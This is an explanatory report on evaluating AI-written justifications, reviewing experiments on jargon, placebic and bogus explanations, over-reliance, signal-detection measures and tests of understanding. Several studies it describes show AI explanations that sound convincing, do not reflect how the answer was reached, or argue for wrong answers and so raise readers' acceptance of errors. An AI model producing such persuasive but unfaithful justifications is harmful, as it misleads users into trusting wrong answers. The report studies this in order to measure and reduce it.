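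A third experiment supported one explanation for this, that a name leads people to infer an underlying cause. That inference is often reasonable. Doctors do tend to name conditions that have an underlying cause, and a pupil who learns that a plant wilts because of a named disease has learned something. But the text doesn't give the cause, so the reader believes that a mechanism exists without knowing what it is. Such a text shouldn't get a rating of "good" on the four-point scale.

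Aslanov, Sudorgina and Kotov (2022), in *The Explanatory Effect of a Label*, replicated the result and found that the effect persisted when people judged from memory a week later, so delaying the rating won't necessarily remove it. Hemmatian and Sloman, in *Explaining without Information*, found that people gave lower ratings to explanations whose labels weren't in common use, even when the label was only a name for the thing to be explained. School science has many familiar labels, such as "gravity" and "adaptation", and a justification can use one without showing what it does in the case at hand.

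### Jargon as a filler of gaps

*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) provides the most thorough evidence, from nine preregistered experiments with 6,698 people. One topic was why some candy gives off light when crushed. The circular explanation was only that crushing candy can result in visible light. A second version added jargon about colliding "charged leptons" and electromagnetic waves, and a third replaced plain words with the jargon to keep the length about the same. Separate experiments made the same changes to minimal explanations and to complete ones, which covered each step from the crushing to the static electricity to the light.

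The table shows how far jargon moved the average rating compared with the plain version. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant.

| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replacing plain words | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10* | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02* | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
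| Complete | −0.08* | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon raised satisfaction only when the explanation was circular. Readers still rated complete explanations at least a point and a half higher than circular ones, and adding jargon closed less than half of that gap. An average satisfaction rating therefore carries some information about the mechanism, but it becomes unreliable when one system writes plainly and another covers its gaps with jargon.

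Cruz and Lombrozo think readers assume that jargon fills the gaps in a circular explanation. Without jargon, even laypeople can see that the explanation leaves something out, but they take a phrase like "base excision repair mechanisms" to be the missing part. In an experiment with 1,014 people, those who read circular explanations with jargon saw fewer gaps in them, which partly accounted for their higher satisfaction. The researchers also considered whether jargon raises satisfaction by making the writer seem more expert. It did make the writer seem more expert, but it did so in complete explanations too, where it didn't raise satisfaction.

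To test whether readers were learning something from the jargon, the researchers replaced real terms with invented ones, such as "dryholysis" for "hydrolysis", from which nobody could learn anything. The invented words still made circular explanations more satisfying, including in a later experiment that presented the explanations as social media posts.

Asking raters "Does anything seem to be missing?" is not enough, because jargon also lowers their ratings of how much seems to be missing. Asking how easy the text was to understand is more useful. Jargon never raised that rating, so a text that readers find satisfying but hard to follow is worth a closer look. *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, an experiment with 650 people, found that jargon made scientific text harder to process even when the text defined the terms, so adding a glossary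 may not remove the difficulty.

Two further experiments by Cruz and Lombrozo reduced the effect. In one, readers tried to answer a follow-up question whose answer appeared only in the complete explanation. In the other, they wrote their own explanation of the phenomenon and then rated the original again. Satisfaction with circular explanations fell by 0.42 points when they contained jargon and rose by 0.13 when they did not.

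### Empty explanations from an AI system

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues applied Langer's idea to software. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food. One group got no explanations, another got real ones, and a third got placebic ones, which conveyed no information. Participants reported similar levels of trust with placebic and real explanations.

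With thirty people in three groups, this is weak evidence that the two are equal. If each group had ten people, a difference would have had to be about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Trusting a recommender is also different from accepting a particular answer for a particular reason. The safer conclusion is that an evaluation comparing real explanations with none can't show that their content made the difference, because it doesn't also compare them with empty explanations.

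Other experiments found that poor explanations can make users less likely to follow an AI. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people whether songs from the Eurovision Song Contest were winners or losers and showed them an AI prediction. Some also saw a "bogus" explanation, which was plausible but didn't reflect how the AI had reached its prediction. They were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw no explanation. Participants tended to go with their own intuition, and most people have opinions about pop songs, so an explanation may have given them something to disagree with.

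Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, used an image classifier. When its explanations were weak and made little sense to people, users significantly underestimated its accuracy. They noticed the poor explanations and wrongly concluded that the answers were less reliable too. The opposite effect, in which fluent reasons lead readers to accept wrong answers, needs a separate test.

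These experiments don't give a single figure for how much an empty explanation raises trust. The effect probably depends on whether users have their own view of the answer and how obviously empty the text is.

### Overrating one's own understanding

Instead of rating the text, an evaluator might ask readers whether they now understand why the answer is correct. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) tested how well people can judge their own understanding. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first learned a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Then they rated themselves again on the same scale.

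Participants rated their own understanding lower once they had tried to explain. Because the person, the item and the scale stayed the same, Rozenblit and Keil concluded that the first ratings had been too high, and they called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. This is a problem for evaluating justifications, because self-ratings are least reliable for the kind of knowledge a justification is supposed to supply. Researchers have found the illusion in experts, novices and children. In *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, Mills and Keil (2004) studied children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade.

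Some of the fall may come from the wording of the question. "How does this work?" can mean "what do I do with it?", and many people can answer that about a zipper. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* argues that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how its parts produce the result. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, also suspected that ambiguous instructions account for part of the illusion. On this view, people have mostly realised what the researcher was asking, rather than discovered their own ignorance. Evaluators would therefore do better to ask "Could you say, step by step, what happens to the clippings?" than "Do you understand why the answer is correct?"

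A second objection is harder to answer. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three preregistered experiments in which explaining one thing also lowered people's ratings of their knowledge of unrelated things. If this finding holds, a reader whose rating falls after writing an explanation may have become more modest in general, without finding a gap in the text.

The evidence that exposing the illusion has practical benefits is weaker. Humiston notes in *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* that an earlier finding, that people hold less extreme political views after trying to explain a policy, has not replicated consistently. This inconsistency concerns political views and does not cast doubt on the drop in self-rated understanding.

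AI systems could make the illusion worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and may mistake a shallow explanation from a trusted source for a deep one. The paper doesn't measure these effects, but its argument fits what Cruz and Lombrozo found when people wrote their own explanations. Those who had read jargon but couldn't reproduce it were especially poor at predicting how good others would find their explanations.

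### Control texts and other design rules

An evaluator can find out how much of a rating comes from the mechanism by mixing control texts in with the real justifications. Two controls are essential: an empty text, which only repeats the answer, and a topical text, like the vague one about the lawn. A third, with an invented technical term, shows how much jargon alone impresses readers. The four versions below each have fifteen words, so length can't explain any difference in their ratings.

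| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Full | Clippings left on the ground decompose, and decomposing plants release nutrients that grass can use. |
| Topical | A lawn needs nutrients over the long term, and its nutrients come from the ground. |
| Empty | Clippings provide needed nutrients because leaving them there gives the lawn nutrients that it needs. |
| Empty, with an invented term | Clippings provide needed nutrients because their gramotic potential gives lawns the nutrients that they need. |

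Each reader should see only one version for any question, but different versions across questions, because readers who see all four side by side will quickly guess the purpose of the study. Cruz and Lombrozo dropped a question about whether the text contained jargon for the same reason when they moved to social media posts.

The controls show how well readers' ratings reflect a missing link. Suppose one group of readers rates the full texts 5.8 out of 7 on average and the topical texts 5.4, while another group rates them 5.5 and 3.1. The first group's ratings are higher but barely drop when the link is missing, so they are a poor basis for comparing two systems. The second group's ratings are much more useful. An evaluator who replaces readers with an AI judge should run the same controls on the judge.

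Readers should also write the reason in their own words, without looking at the justification, before they rate it. A reader of the full text might write "the cut grass rots and feeds the soil", and a reader of the topical text might write the same because she already knew it. Her high rating would then reflect her own knowledge, and only comparing the written reasons across versions would reveal this. Writing the reason can itself lower ratings, as the work on the illusion of explanatory depth suggests, so readers of every version need to do it.

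Evaluators should measure each reader's expertise with a short test of the relevant facts, since people's ratings of their own knowledge are unreliable. Before showing the justification, they should ask which answer the reader favours. They should also describe what depends on her judgement, and report results for novices and experts separately. To a soil scientist, "humification" (the conversion of dead plant matter into humus) is a process she could describe in detail, so a justification that uses the word may give her the mechanism. A ten-year-old might find the same justification just as satisfying but learn nothing from it.

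## Testing whether justifications help readers tell right answers from wrong ones

Readers can be as satisfied with a justification for a wrong answer as with one for a right answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, showed 308 people a language model's answers to difficult factual questions and asked them to rate how well each response justified its answer, from 1 to 7. Responses with an explanation but no links to sources averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. To test whether a justification helps readers decide what to accept, an evaluator therefore has to include wrong answers and count how often readers accept them. Researchers call accepting wrong answers over-reliance.

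### Judging answers with and without the justification

The experiment runs as follows.

1. The evaluator collects questions with the system's own answers and justifications, choosing them so that a fixed share of the answers, often half, is wrong.
2. Each reader sees some answers alone and others with their justifications, and never sees the same question twice.
3. The reader marks each answer as correct or incorrect without looking anything up, preferably for pay that depends on getting it right.
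4. The evaluator works out four acceptance rates: for right answers and for wrong answers, each with and without the justification.
5. The evaluator compares the rates. A useful justification widens the gap between the acceptance of right answers and the acceptance of wrong ones.

The test needs more wrong answers than a reader would normally see. If a system is right 95% of the time, someone who judges sixteen of its answers will usually see one mistake or none, which is too few to measure whether they catch mistakes. But readers who see many errors may become more suspicious than they would be in ordinary use. Kim and colleagues made half of the answers in their study wrong, but didn't tell participants this or give them feedback between questions.

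Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, ran the experiment with 19 undergraduates. They chose 40 competition-style maths problems that a language model had answered, 20 correctly and 20 incorrectly. Each student judged eight answers without a justification and eight with the model's justification, alternating between the two, and had at most four minutes per answer. Students could not use scratch paper, calculators or chatbots, and they earned more if they were more accurate. To take part, they had to pass a screening test of similar judgements.

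The students correctly judged 83.6% of the answers they saw alone and 80.9% of those they saw with a justification. Each percentage comes from 152 judgements, so the difference is about four judgements. A rough 95% interval for the effect of the justifications runs from a loss of 11 percentage points to a gain of 6. Zhu and colleagues conclude that justifications added little for students who could already assess the answers on their own. Their data support this better than their other claim, that justifications can hurt.

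In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) used another version of the design, in which the same reader answers the same question three times. The 27 students solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered first alone, then after seeing an AI model's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation, which was either a text or a heat map of the image.

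| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made students more accurate, and the explanation only made them more confident. Comparing students who worked alone with students who had both would have made the explanation seem responsible for a gain that came entirely from the answer. However, the design may underestimate the effect an explanation can have, because people who have just committed to an answer twice may be reluctant to change their minds.

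### Discriminability and criterion

A justification may help readers see which answers are right, or it may only make them more willing to accept any answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, separates these effects. Let H be the share of right answers that readers accept and F the share of wrong answers that they accept. Then

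discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into the point on the standard normal curve with that share of the area below it, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The theory assumes that each answer gives the reader an impression of how right it looks. Impressions from right answers average d′ standard deviations higher than those from wrong answers, and the reader accepts any answer whose impression exceeds her cutoff. The criterion is the position of that cutoff relative to the midpoint between the two averages. It is 0 for a reader with no leaning either way and negative for one who accepts answers readily.

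The invented example below shows why the distinction matters. The last two columns give the share of verdicts that are correct when half of the answers in the test are right and when 90% are.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Correct verdicts, half right | Correct verdicts, 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 69% | 31% | 0.99 | 0.00 | 69% | 69% |
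| With justification | 84% | 50% | 0.99 | −0.50 | 67% | 81% |

This justification doesn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. But an evaluator who used mostly right answers would report a gain of 12 points, because the justification leads readers to accept more answers, which raises their score when most answers are right.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to very hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The readers knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong. The table gives the published acceptance rates, with d′ and c calculated from them.

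| What readers saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

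Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against the answer improved readers' ability to tell right from wrong, but their own rates don't support this. Discriminability was at least as high with the full reasoning as with the arguments for and against, and readers who saw the summary accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than readers who saw nothing. The arguments for and against differ mainly in that they didn't shift readers' criterion for accepting an answer, whereas the one-sided argument and the full reasoning made readers more lenient.

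All of these differences are uncertain because each rate comes from about 100 judgements, which gives each d′ a standard error of roughly 0.18. Even the largest gap, between the full reasoning and no explanation, is only about 1.6 standard errors.

The main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was 47.3% for readers with no explanation and 40.9% for those who saw both sides. These figures depend heavily on the mix of right and wrong answers in the test. If the same readers used a system that was right 90% of the time, and accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, false trust would be about 9% and 7%. A reader can also get a low figure by rejecting nearly everything, so the figure means little without the acceptance rate for right answers.

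### Error verifiability and the balanced score

Zhu and colleagues use the term error verifiability for how well a justification lets a reader judge whether an answer is correct. Their score also takes into account how hard the answer was to judge without the justification. They sort answers into four cells by whether the answer is right and whether a reader who sees it alone accepts it. In each cell, they work out the share of correct verdicts once readers see the justification. The balanced score, v_bal, is the plain average of the four shares:

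v_bal = ¼ × (v[wrong, accepted] + v[wrong, rejected] + v[right, rejected] + v[right, accepted])

The example below is for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. AI models stood in for the readers.

| Answer | Verdict without the justification | What the justification should do | Correct verdicts with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | Expose the error | 0.293 |
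| Wrong | Rejected | Leave the rejection in place | 0.679 |
| Right | Rejected | Show that the answer is right | 0.585 |
| Right | Accepted | Leave the acceptance in place | 0.944 |

The average is 0.625. The main weakness is in the first row, where wrong answers looked right on their own and the justifications exposed the error less than a third of the time.

A reader who accepts everything gets a score of 0.5. She misjudges every wrong answer, so those two cells are 0, and judges every right answer correctly, so the other two are 1. The average is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. The number of answers in each cell doesn't affect this average, so she still gets 0.5 when the system is right 90% of the time, even though 90% of her verdicts are then correct. A reader who rejects everything also gets 0.5, and so does one who ignores the justification and repeats her earlier verdicts.

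Suppose a more careful reader judges 1,000 answers from the same system, 900 of them right. Without justifications, she accepts 60 of the wrong answers and 700 of the right ones. With justifications, her verdicts are correct on 18 of the 60 wrong answers she had accepted (0.30), 30 of the 40 wrong answers she had rejected (0.75), 120 of the 200 right answers she had rejected (0.60) and 665 of the 700 right answers she had accepted (0.95). These shares average to a score of 0.65. Only 83.3% of her verdicts are correct, so plain accuracy ranks her below a reader who accepts everything and gets 90%, even though she catches 48 of the 100 errors.

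A high balanced score, however, may reflect the readers' own ability rather than the justifications. Suppose readers would judge 80% of the answers correctly without justifications, with mistakes that fall at random. If they ignore the justifications they are shown, they will still be right about 80% of the time in every cell, and the score will be about 0.8. To find out how much the justifications add, the evaluator can have another group judge the answers alone, score its verdicts in the same way, and compare the two scores.

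The score also depends on whose verdicts define the cells. In the student study, Zhu and colleagues picked ten problems for each cell based on an AI model's quick verdicts on the bare answers, so those verdicts were wrong on half of the problems. The students judged 83.6% of the same bare answers correctly, so problems that are hard for an AI model to judge quickly were evidently not always hard for a good maths student.

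### Two experiments with opposite results

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found no benefit from explanations in an experiment with 320 people. Participants predicted from a short record either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a pupil would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction, and the others also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

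Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four groups. People followed the AI more often when they saw the neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone, but the most persuasive explanations didn't increase this further. In an exploratory analysis, much of the additional reliance was on wrong predictions. The explanations seem to have made people more willing to accept the AI's predictions without making them better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

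Cohen and colleagues got a far better result with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Their 80 students answered ten logical-reasoning questions with the help of ChatGPT-5's predictions, six of which were right and four wrong. Students who saw only the predictions chose the correct option 48.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for those who also saw the model's explanations. The rate was 55.5% with explanations written by people and 47.0% with the model's stated probability for each option.

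The 24-point gain has two parts. Students agreed with 62.5% of the right predictions when they saw only the prediction and with 89.2% when they saw the explanation. Since six in ten predictions were right, this increase accounts for 16 points. The other 8 points come from wrong predictions, which students rejected in favor of the correct option 27.5% of the time without the explanation and 47.5% of the time with it.

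Some of the first part could come from students becoming more willing to follow the AI. Students who saw only the predictions trusted them too little, since they would have scored 60% by copying every one. But greater willingness can't explain why students who saw explanations also answered correctly more often when the AI was wrong, or why they did better than the AI alone. The explanations seem to have helped them reason about the questions.

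The evidence for the second part is limited because it comes from four questions and 20 students per group, with 38 recoveries out of 80 in one group and 22 out of 80 in the other. If one of the four wrong explanations happened to be easy to reject, it could account for much of the difference.

Other experiments show smaller gains or none. In an early experiment, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, 2020) found that people made somewhat better decisions about the fat content of food when they saw explanations of the AI's recommendations. The table shows the share of correct decisions or verdicts in each experiment. The figures for Kim and colleagues average their results for right and wrong answers.

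| Experiment | Task | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Law-school admission questions | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Fat content of food | 68% | 74% |
| Palod and colleagues | Hard science and maths problems | 53.8% | 56.2% to 60.4% |
| Kim and colleagues | Hard factual questions | 44.5% | 47.7% |
| Cohen and colleagues | Visual puzzles, after the AI's answer | 49.8% | 48.8% |
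| Zhu and colleagues | Competition-style maths problems | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| Marusich and colleagues | Income and school results | No significant difference | No significant difference |

### Whether the reader can check the text

The most plausible reason the law-school result differs from the income and grades result is that readers could check only the law-school explanations. A logical-reasoning question contains everything needed to answer it, so if an explanation says that an option contradicts the second sentence of the passage, the reader can go back and look.

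A reader can't do the same with a prediction about a pupil's grades. One record in the study by Marusich and colleagues describes a 17-year-old who studies five to ten hours a week, has never failed a class and has missed school twice. An explanation can point out that two absences is low, but the reader can see this for herself. The record doesn't contain enough information to determine whether the pupil passed, so an explanation can be as reasonable for a wrong prediction as for a right one.

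The visual puzzles fall in between. The shapes are on the screen, but the reader has to turn sentences about them back into pictures, which Cohen and colleagues suggest may take too much effort. In a second experiment with these puzzles, 100 students worked alone or with one of four kinds of AI support. Those who worked alone solved 24.6% of them, and the four supported groups solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among the supported groups. Students who saw written explanations recovered from only 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any supported group, though this difference also just missed significance.

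Kim and colleagues provide more direct evidence that checking matters. They used factual questions that most people get wrong, so participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, and d′ was negative.

| What the response included | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
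| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Explanations mostly made people more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Links to sources were the only addition that reduced over-reliance, and they didn't make people less willing to accept right answers. Adding an explanation alongside the links undid most of the reduction.

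The links in this experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages, which isn't always true of sources that AI systems supply. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened one. Those who opened a source were more likely to reach the correct answer when the AI was wrong (37.0% compared with 24.2%), but they may already have been more careful.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained statements that contradicted the answer. One response claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Participants still accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted it, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose by accident on only three questions, so the questions themselves may explain part of the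 difference.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a similar pattern in an experiment on AI-assisted fact-checking. The evidence behind the AI's output mattered most to participants, whether or not they also saw an explanation. They used explanations mainly to spot where the system might be less reliable. They also engaged with sources much more when the evidence appeared next to the output than when it was only linked, as is usual.

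### What the reader already knows

A justification can't add much for readers who are already good at judging the answers, such as the maths students in the study by Zhu and colleagues, who were right more than four times out of five without help. Palod and colleagues asked readers how familiar each problem was before showing them the AI's answer, which makes it possible to compare levels of knowledge within one experiment.

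| Reader's view of the problem | Correct verdicts, answer alone | Correct verdicts, with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer immediately | 80.0% | 61.5% to 79.2% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 51.8% to 64.0% |
| Can't solve it | 46.7% | 51.2% to 58.9% |

All four kinds of explanation were associated with better judgements by readers who couldn't immediately solve the problem, and with slightly or much worse judgements by those who could. The top row probably includes a dozen or two judgements per group, so the apparent harm to knowledgeable readers could easily be due to chance.

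However, arguments can mislead people even on questions they answer well. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collected 3,000 ratings of possible answers to common-sense questions, on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). One question is where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct option is a bedroom. Some raters saw an AI-written argument that the answer was plausible, some saw one that it was implausible, and some saw both. Palta and colleagues compared these ratings with earlier ratings of the same answers without any argument. The table shows the average ratings for the two question sets, one on social situations and one on general knowledge.

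| Question set | Argument shown | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations | None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 |
| Social situations | For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| Social situations | For and against | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 |
| General knowledge | None | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| General knowledge | For the answer | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| General knowledge | For and against | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

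An argument for a wrong answer raised the answer's rating by almost half a point, but an argument for a correct answer, surprisingly, lowered it. Palta and colleagues suggest that people expect others to say no more than they need to, so a paragraph arguing that something obvious is "plausible" makes them doubt that it is obvious. Together, the two effects nearly halved the gap between the ratings of correct and wrong answers.

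The earlier ratings came from different raters, and rating plausibility isn't the same as accepting an answer. But the result is a counterexample to the idea that a reader with good judgement can safely ignore a bad argument.

Justifications seem most useful to readers who couldn't have found the answer themselves but can check the reasoning once they see it. The law-school students fit this description best. Readers who already know the answer don't need the justification, and readers who can't check it can judge it only by its tone. This account fits most of the results, but no single experiment has tested it. Cohen and colleagues point out that their studies differ in task, AI model and explanation style, so they can't say which of these caused the results to differ. A more direct test would give readers the same law-school questions and explanations but remove the passage for half the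 readers before the explanation appears.

### Whether the text covers the other options

The law-school explanations could also have helped because Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to briefly explain every answer option, including the ones it rejected. When the model's prediction was wrong, a student who doubted it could therefore read what the model had written about the correct option. An explanation that argues only for the chosen answer doesn't give students that information.

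Results are mixed for readers who saw arguments for and against a single answer. In the study by Palod and colleagues, these readers accepted wrong answers least often. In the study by Palta and colleagues, seeing both sides made readers' ratings of right and wrong answers more similar. Readers' prior knowledge may explain the difference. They can learn something new from arguments against a wrong answer to a hard physics problem, but arguments against listening to the radio in a bedroom mostly make them doubt something they had already judged correctly.

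Explaining the answer options is unlikely to be the whole reason for the law-school result. The human-written explanations came from a commercial preparation guide, and earlier researchers had added explanations for the options that the guide left out. If students saw these too, explaining the options would have helped both groups, but only the AI-written explanations led to a large gain.

### Confidence and preference as substitutes

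Some researchers ask readers how likely an answer is to be right instead of asking for a yes or no. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 people read language models' explanations and estimate the probability that each answer was correct. They compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to the possible answers. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely the two match the actual share of correct answers, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

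Readers overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the default explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Both gaps narrowed when the explanations expressed a level of doubt that matched the model's own confidence. This helps only to the extent that the model's confidence tracks its errors. Zhu and colleagues found that rewording low-confidence justifications to sound uncertain barely improved error verifiability, though they used AI raters rather than people.

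Asking readers which kind of justification helps them most is less reliable. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. They kept only the problems it solved correctly in every format, then planted one error in some of the solutions. Fifty people looked for the errors and later chose the format they preferred overall. The table shows four of the formats.

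| Format | Preferred it | Flagged an error in correct reasoning | Located the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then the steps | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by steps, was among the worst for finding errors. Participants voted the format that uses a series of smaller problems best for locating mistakes, but it led to the most false alarms.

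These percentages come from small samples. The false-alarm rates for plain reasoning and smaller problems would fit 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 24, a difference that chance could easily produce. The gap between plain reasoning and the plan in locating errors is much larger and less likely to be due to chance. Each participant also saw the same problem in all six formats, some with the error and some without, so a careful reader could have found the error by comparing them, which someone who sees only one justification can't do.

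Palod and colleagues found a related problem when they asked readers whether an explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Readers who found the full reasoning helpful accepted more answers than those who found it unhelpful (86.7% against 35.6%), but fewer of their verdicts were right (55.8% against 66.7%). The one-sided argument, which a different model wrote after the AI had answered, was rated helpful most often (83.0%, against 56.5% for the full reasoning).

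### How many judgements a test needs

Most of these experiments are too small to settle how readers treat wrong answers. If justifications reduced the share of wrong answers readers accept from 55% to 45%, a worthwhile improvement, an experiment would need about 390 judgements of wrong answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Kim and colleagues had 308 per condition, Palod and colleagues about 100, Cohen and colleagues 80 in the law-school study, and Zhu and colleagues about 76. The real requirement is higher because one person's judgements tend to be similar, as do different people's judgements of the same question. Adding readers doesn't make up for the similarity between judgements of the same question if they all judge the same four wrong answers.

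Evaluators should publish all four acceptance rates and the number of readers, questions and judgements behind each. Anyone can then use the rates to calculate d′ and the criterion, and to estimate how accurate readers would be with a system that makes fewer mistakes than the one tested. That estimate assumes the acceptance rates would stay the same, but readers who rarely see errors may well stop looking for them.

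## Testing whether readers understand why the answer is correct

Suppose a pupil reads that day length changes through the year because of Earth's tilt, and she marks the answer as correct. When her teacher asks why, she says the tilt brings her half of the planet nearer to the sun in summer, so the sun shines on it for longer. An accept-or-reject experiment would count her verdict as a success, but her reason is wrong, because being nearer to the sun does not make it stay up longer. Asking her whether she understands would not help much, since people overestimate how well they understand mechanisms. The evaluator has to give her a task that is hard to do without knowing the right reason.

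### Four tests on one example

Suppose the justification reads: "Earth spins on a tilted axis that points the same way all year. In June the northern half leans toward the sun, so more than half of each northern circle of latitude is in sunlight. Earth's spin carries a northern town around its circle once a day, so the town gets more than twelve hours of light."

The mechanism has three parts. Earth's fixed tilt makes its northern half lean toward the sun in June, this lean puts more than half of the town's circle in sunlight, and Earth's spin carries the town around that circle. The table gives invented items that test whether a reader understands these parts.

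| Test | Item | Full-credit answer |
|---|---|---|
| Restating the reason | Without looking back, explain why London's days are longer in June than in December. | All three links, in the reader's own words |
| New question, same mechanism | In which month does the southern tip of Chile have its longest days, and why? | December, because the southern half then leans toward the sun |
| What would change the answer | Would London's longest day get longer, get shorter or stay the same if the tilt were 10 degrees instead of 23.4? What if Earth's orbit were a perfect circle? | Shorter for the smaller tilt, the same for the circular orbit |
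| Planted gap | "The northern half leans toward the sun in June. A northern town therefore gets more than twelve hours of light." Is a step missing, and if so, which? | More than half of the town's circle of latitude is in sunlight |

A formula confirms the answers to the third item. Ignoring the bending of light by the atmosphere, the longest day at latitude φ on a planet with a 24-hour day and tilt δ lasts

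hours of daylight = (24 / 180°) × arccos(−tan φ × tan δ)

For London, at 51.5 degrees north, the formula gives a longest day of 16.4 hours with Earth's real tilt and 13.7 hours with a tilt of 10 degrees. The formula doesn't include distance from the sun, so the shape of the orbit doesn't affect the length of the longest day.

When readers restate why an answer is correct, a rater can give one point for each link in the reasoning and none for vocabulary. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) offers a model for partial credit in its scoring of equations for the length of a fence. An equation that treated the plot as an ordinary rectangle, and so ignored the gate or missing side that made the problem different, earned one point. An equation with a single error earned two, and a correct one earned three. Two raters who didn't know which group each answer came from agreed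 on 98% of the scores.

Asking readers to restate a justification does not test their understanding if they have memorised the sentences. Delaying the test helps, and so does asking about a particular place, because readers then have to apply the explanation to that place. The test can also be unfair to a ten-year-old who understands the reason but writes badly, so a rater might let her draw the answer or explain it aloud.

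A test that asks readers a new question should score the answer and the reason separately. June and December are the only plausible months, so a reader who guesses will be right half the time. A pupil from Chile knows that December is summer there and can answer without thinking about the tilt. Multiple-choice questions are also often too easy. In *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (2026), students scored above 87% on multiple-choice questions whichever kind of AI explanation they had read. On open-ended questions, students who read varied explanations scored 7.74% higher than those who read generic ones.

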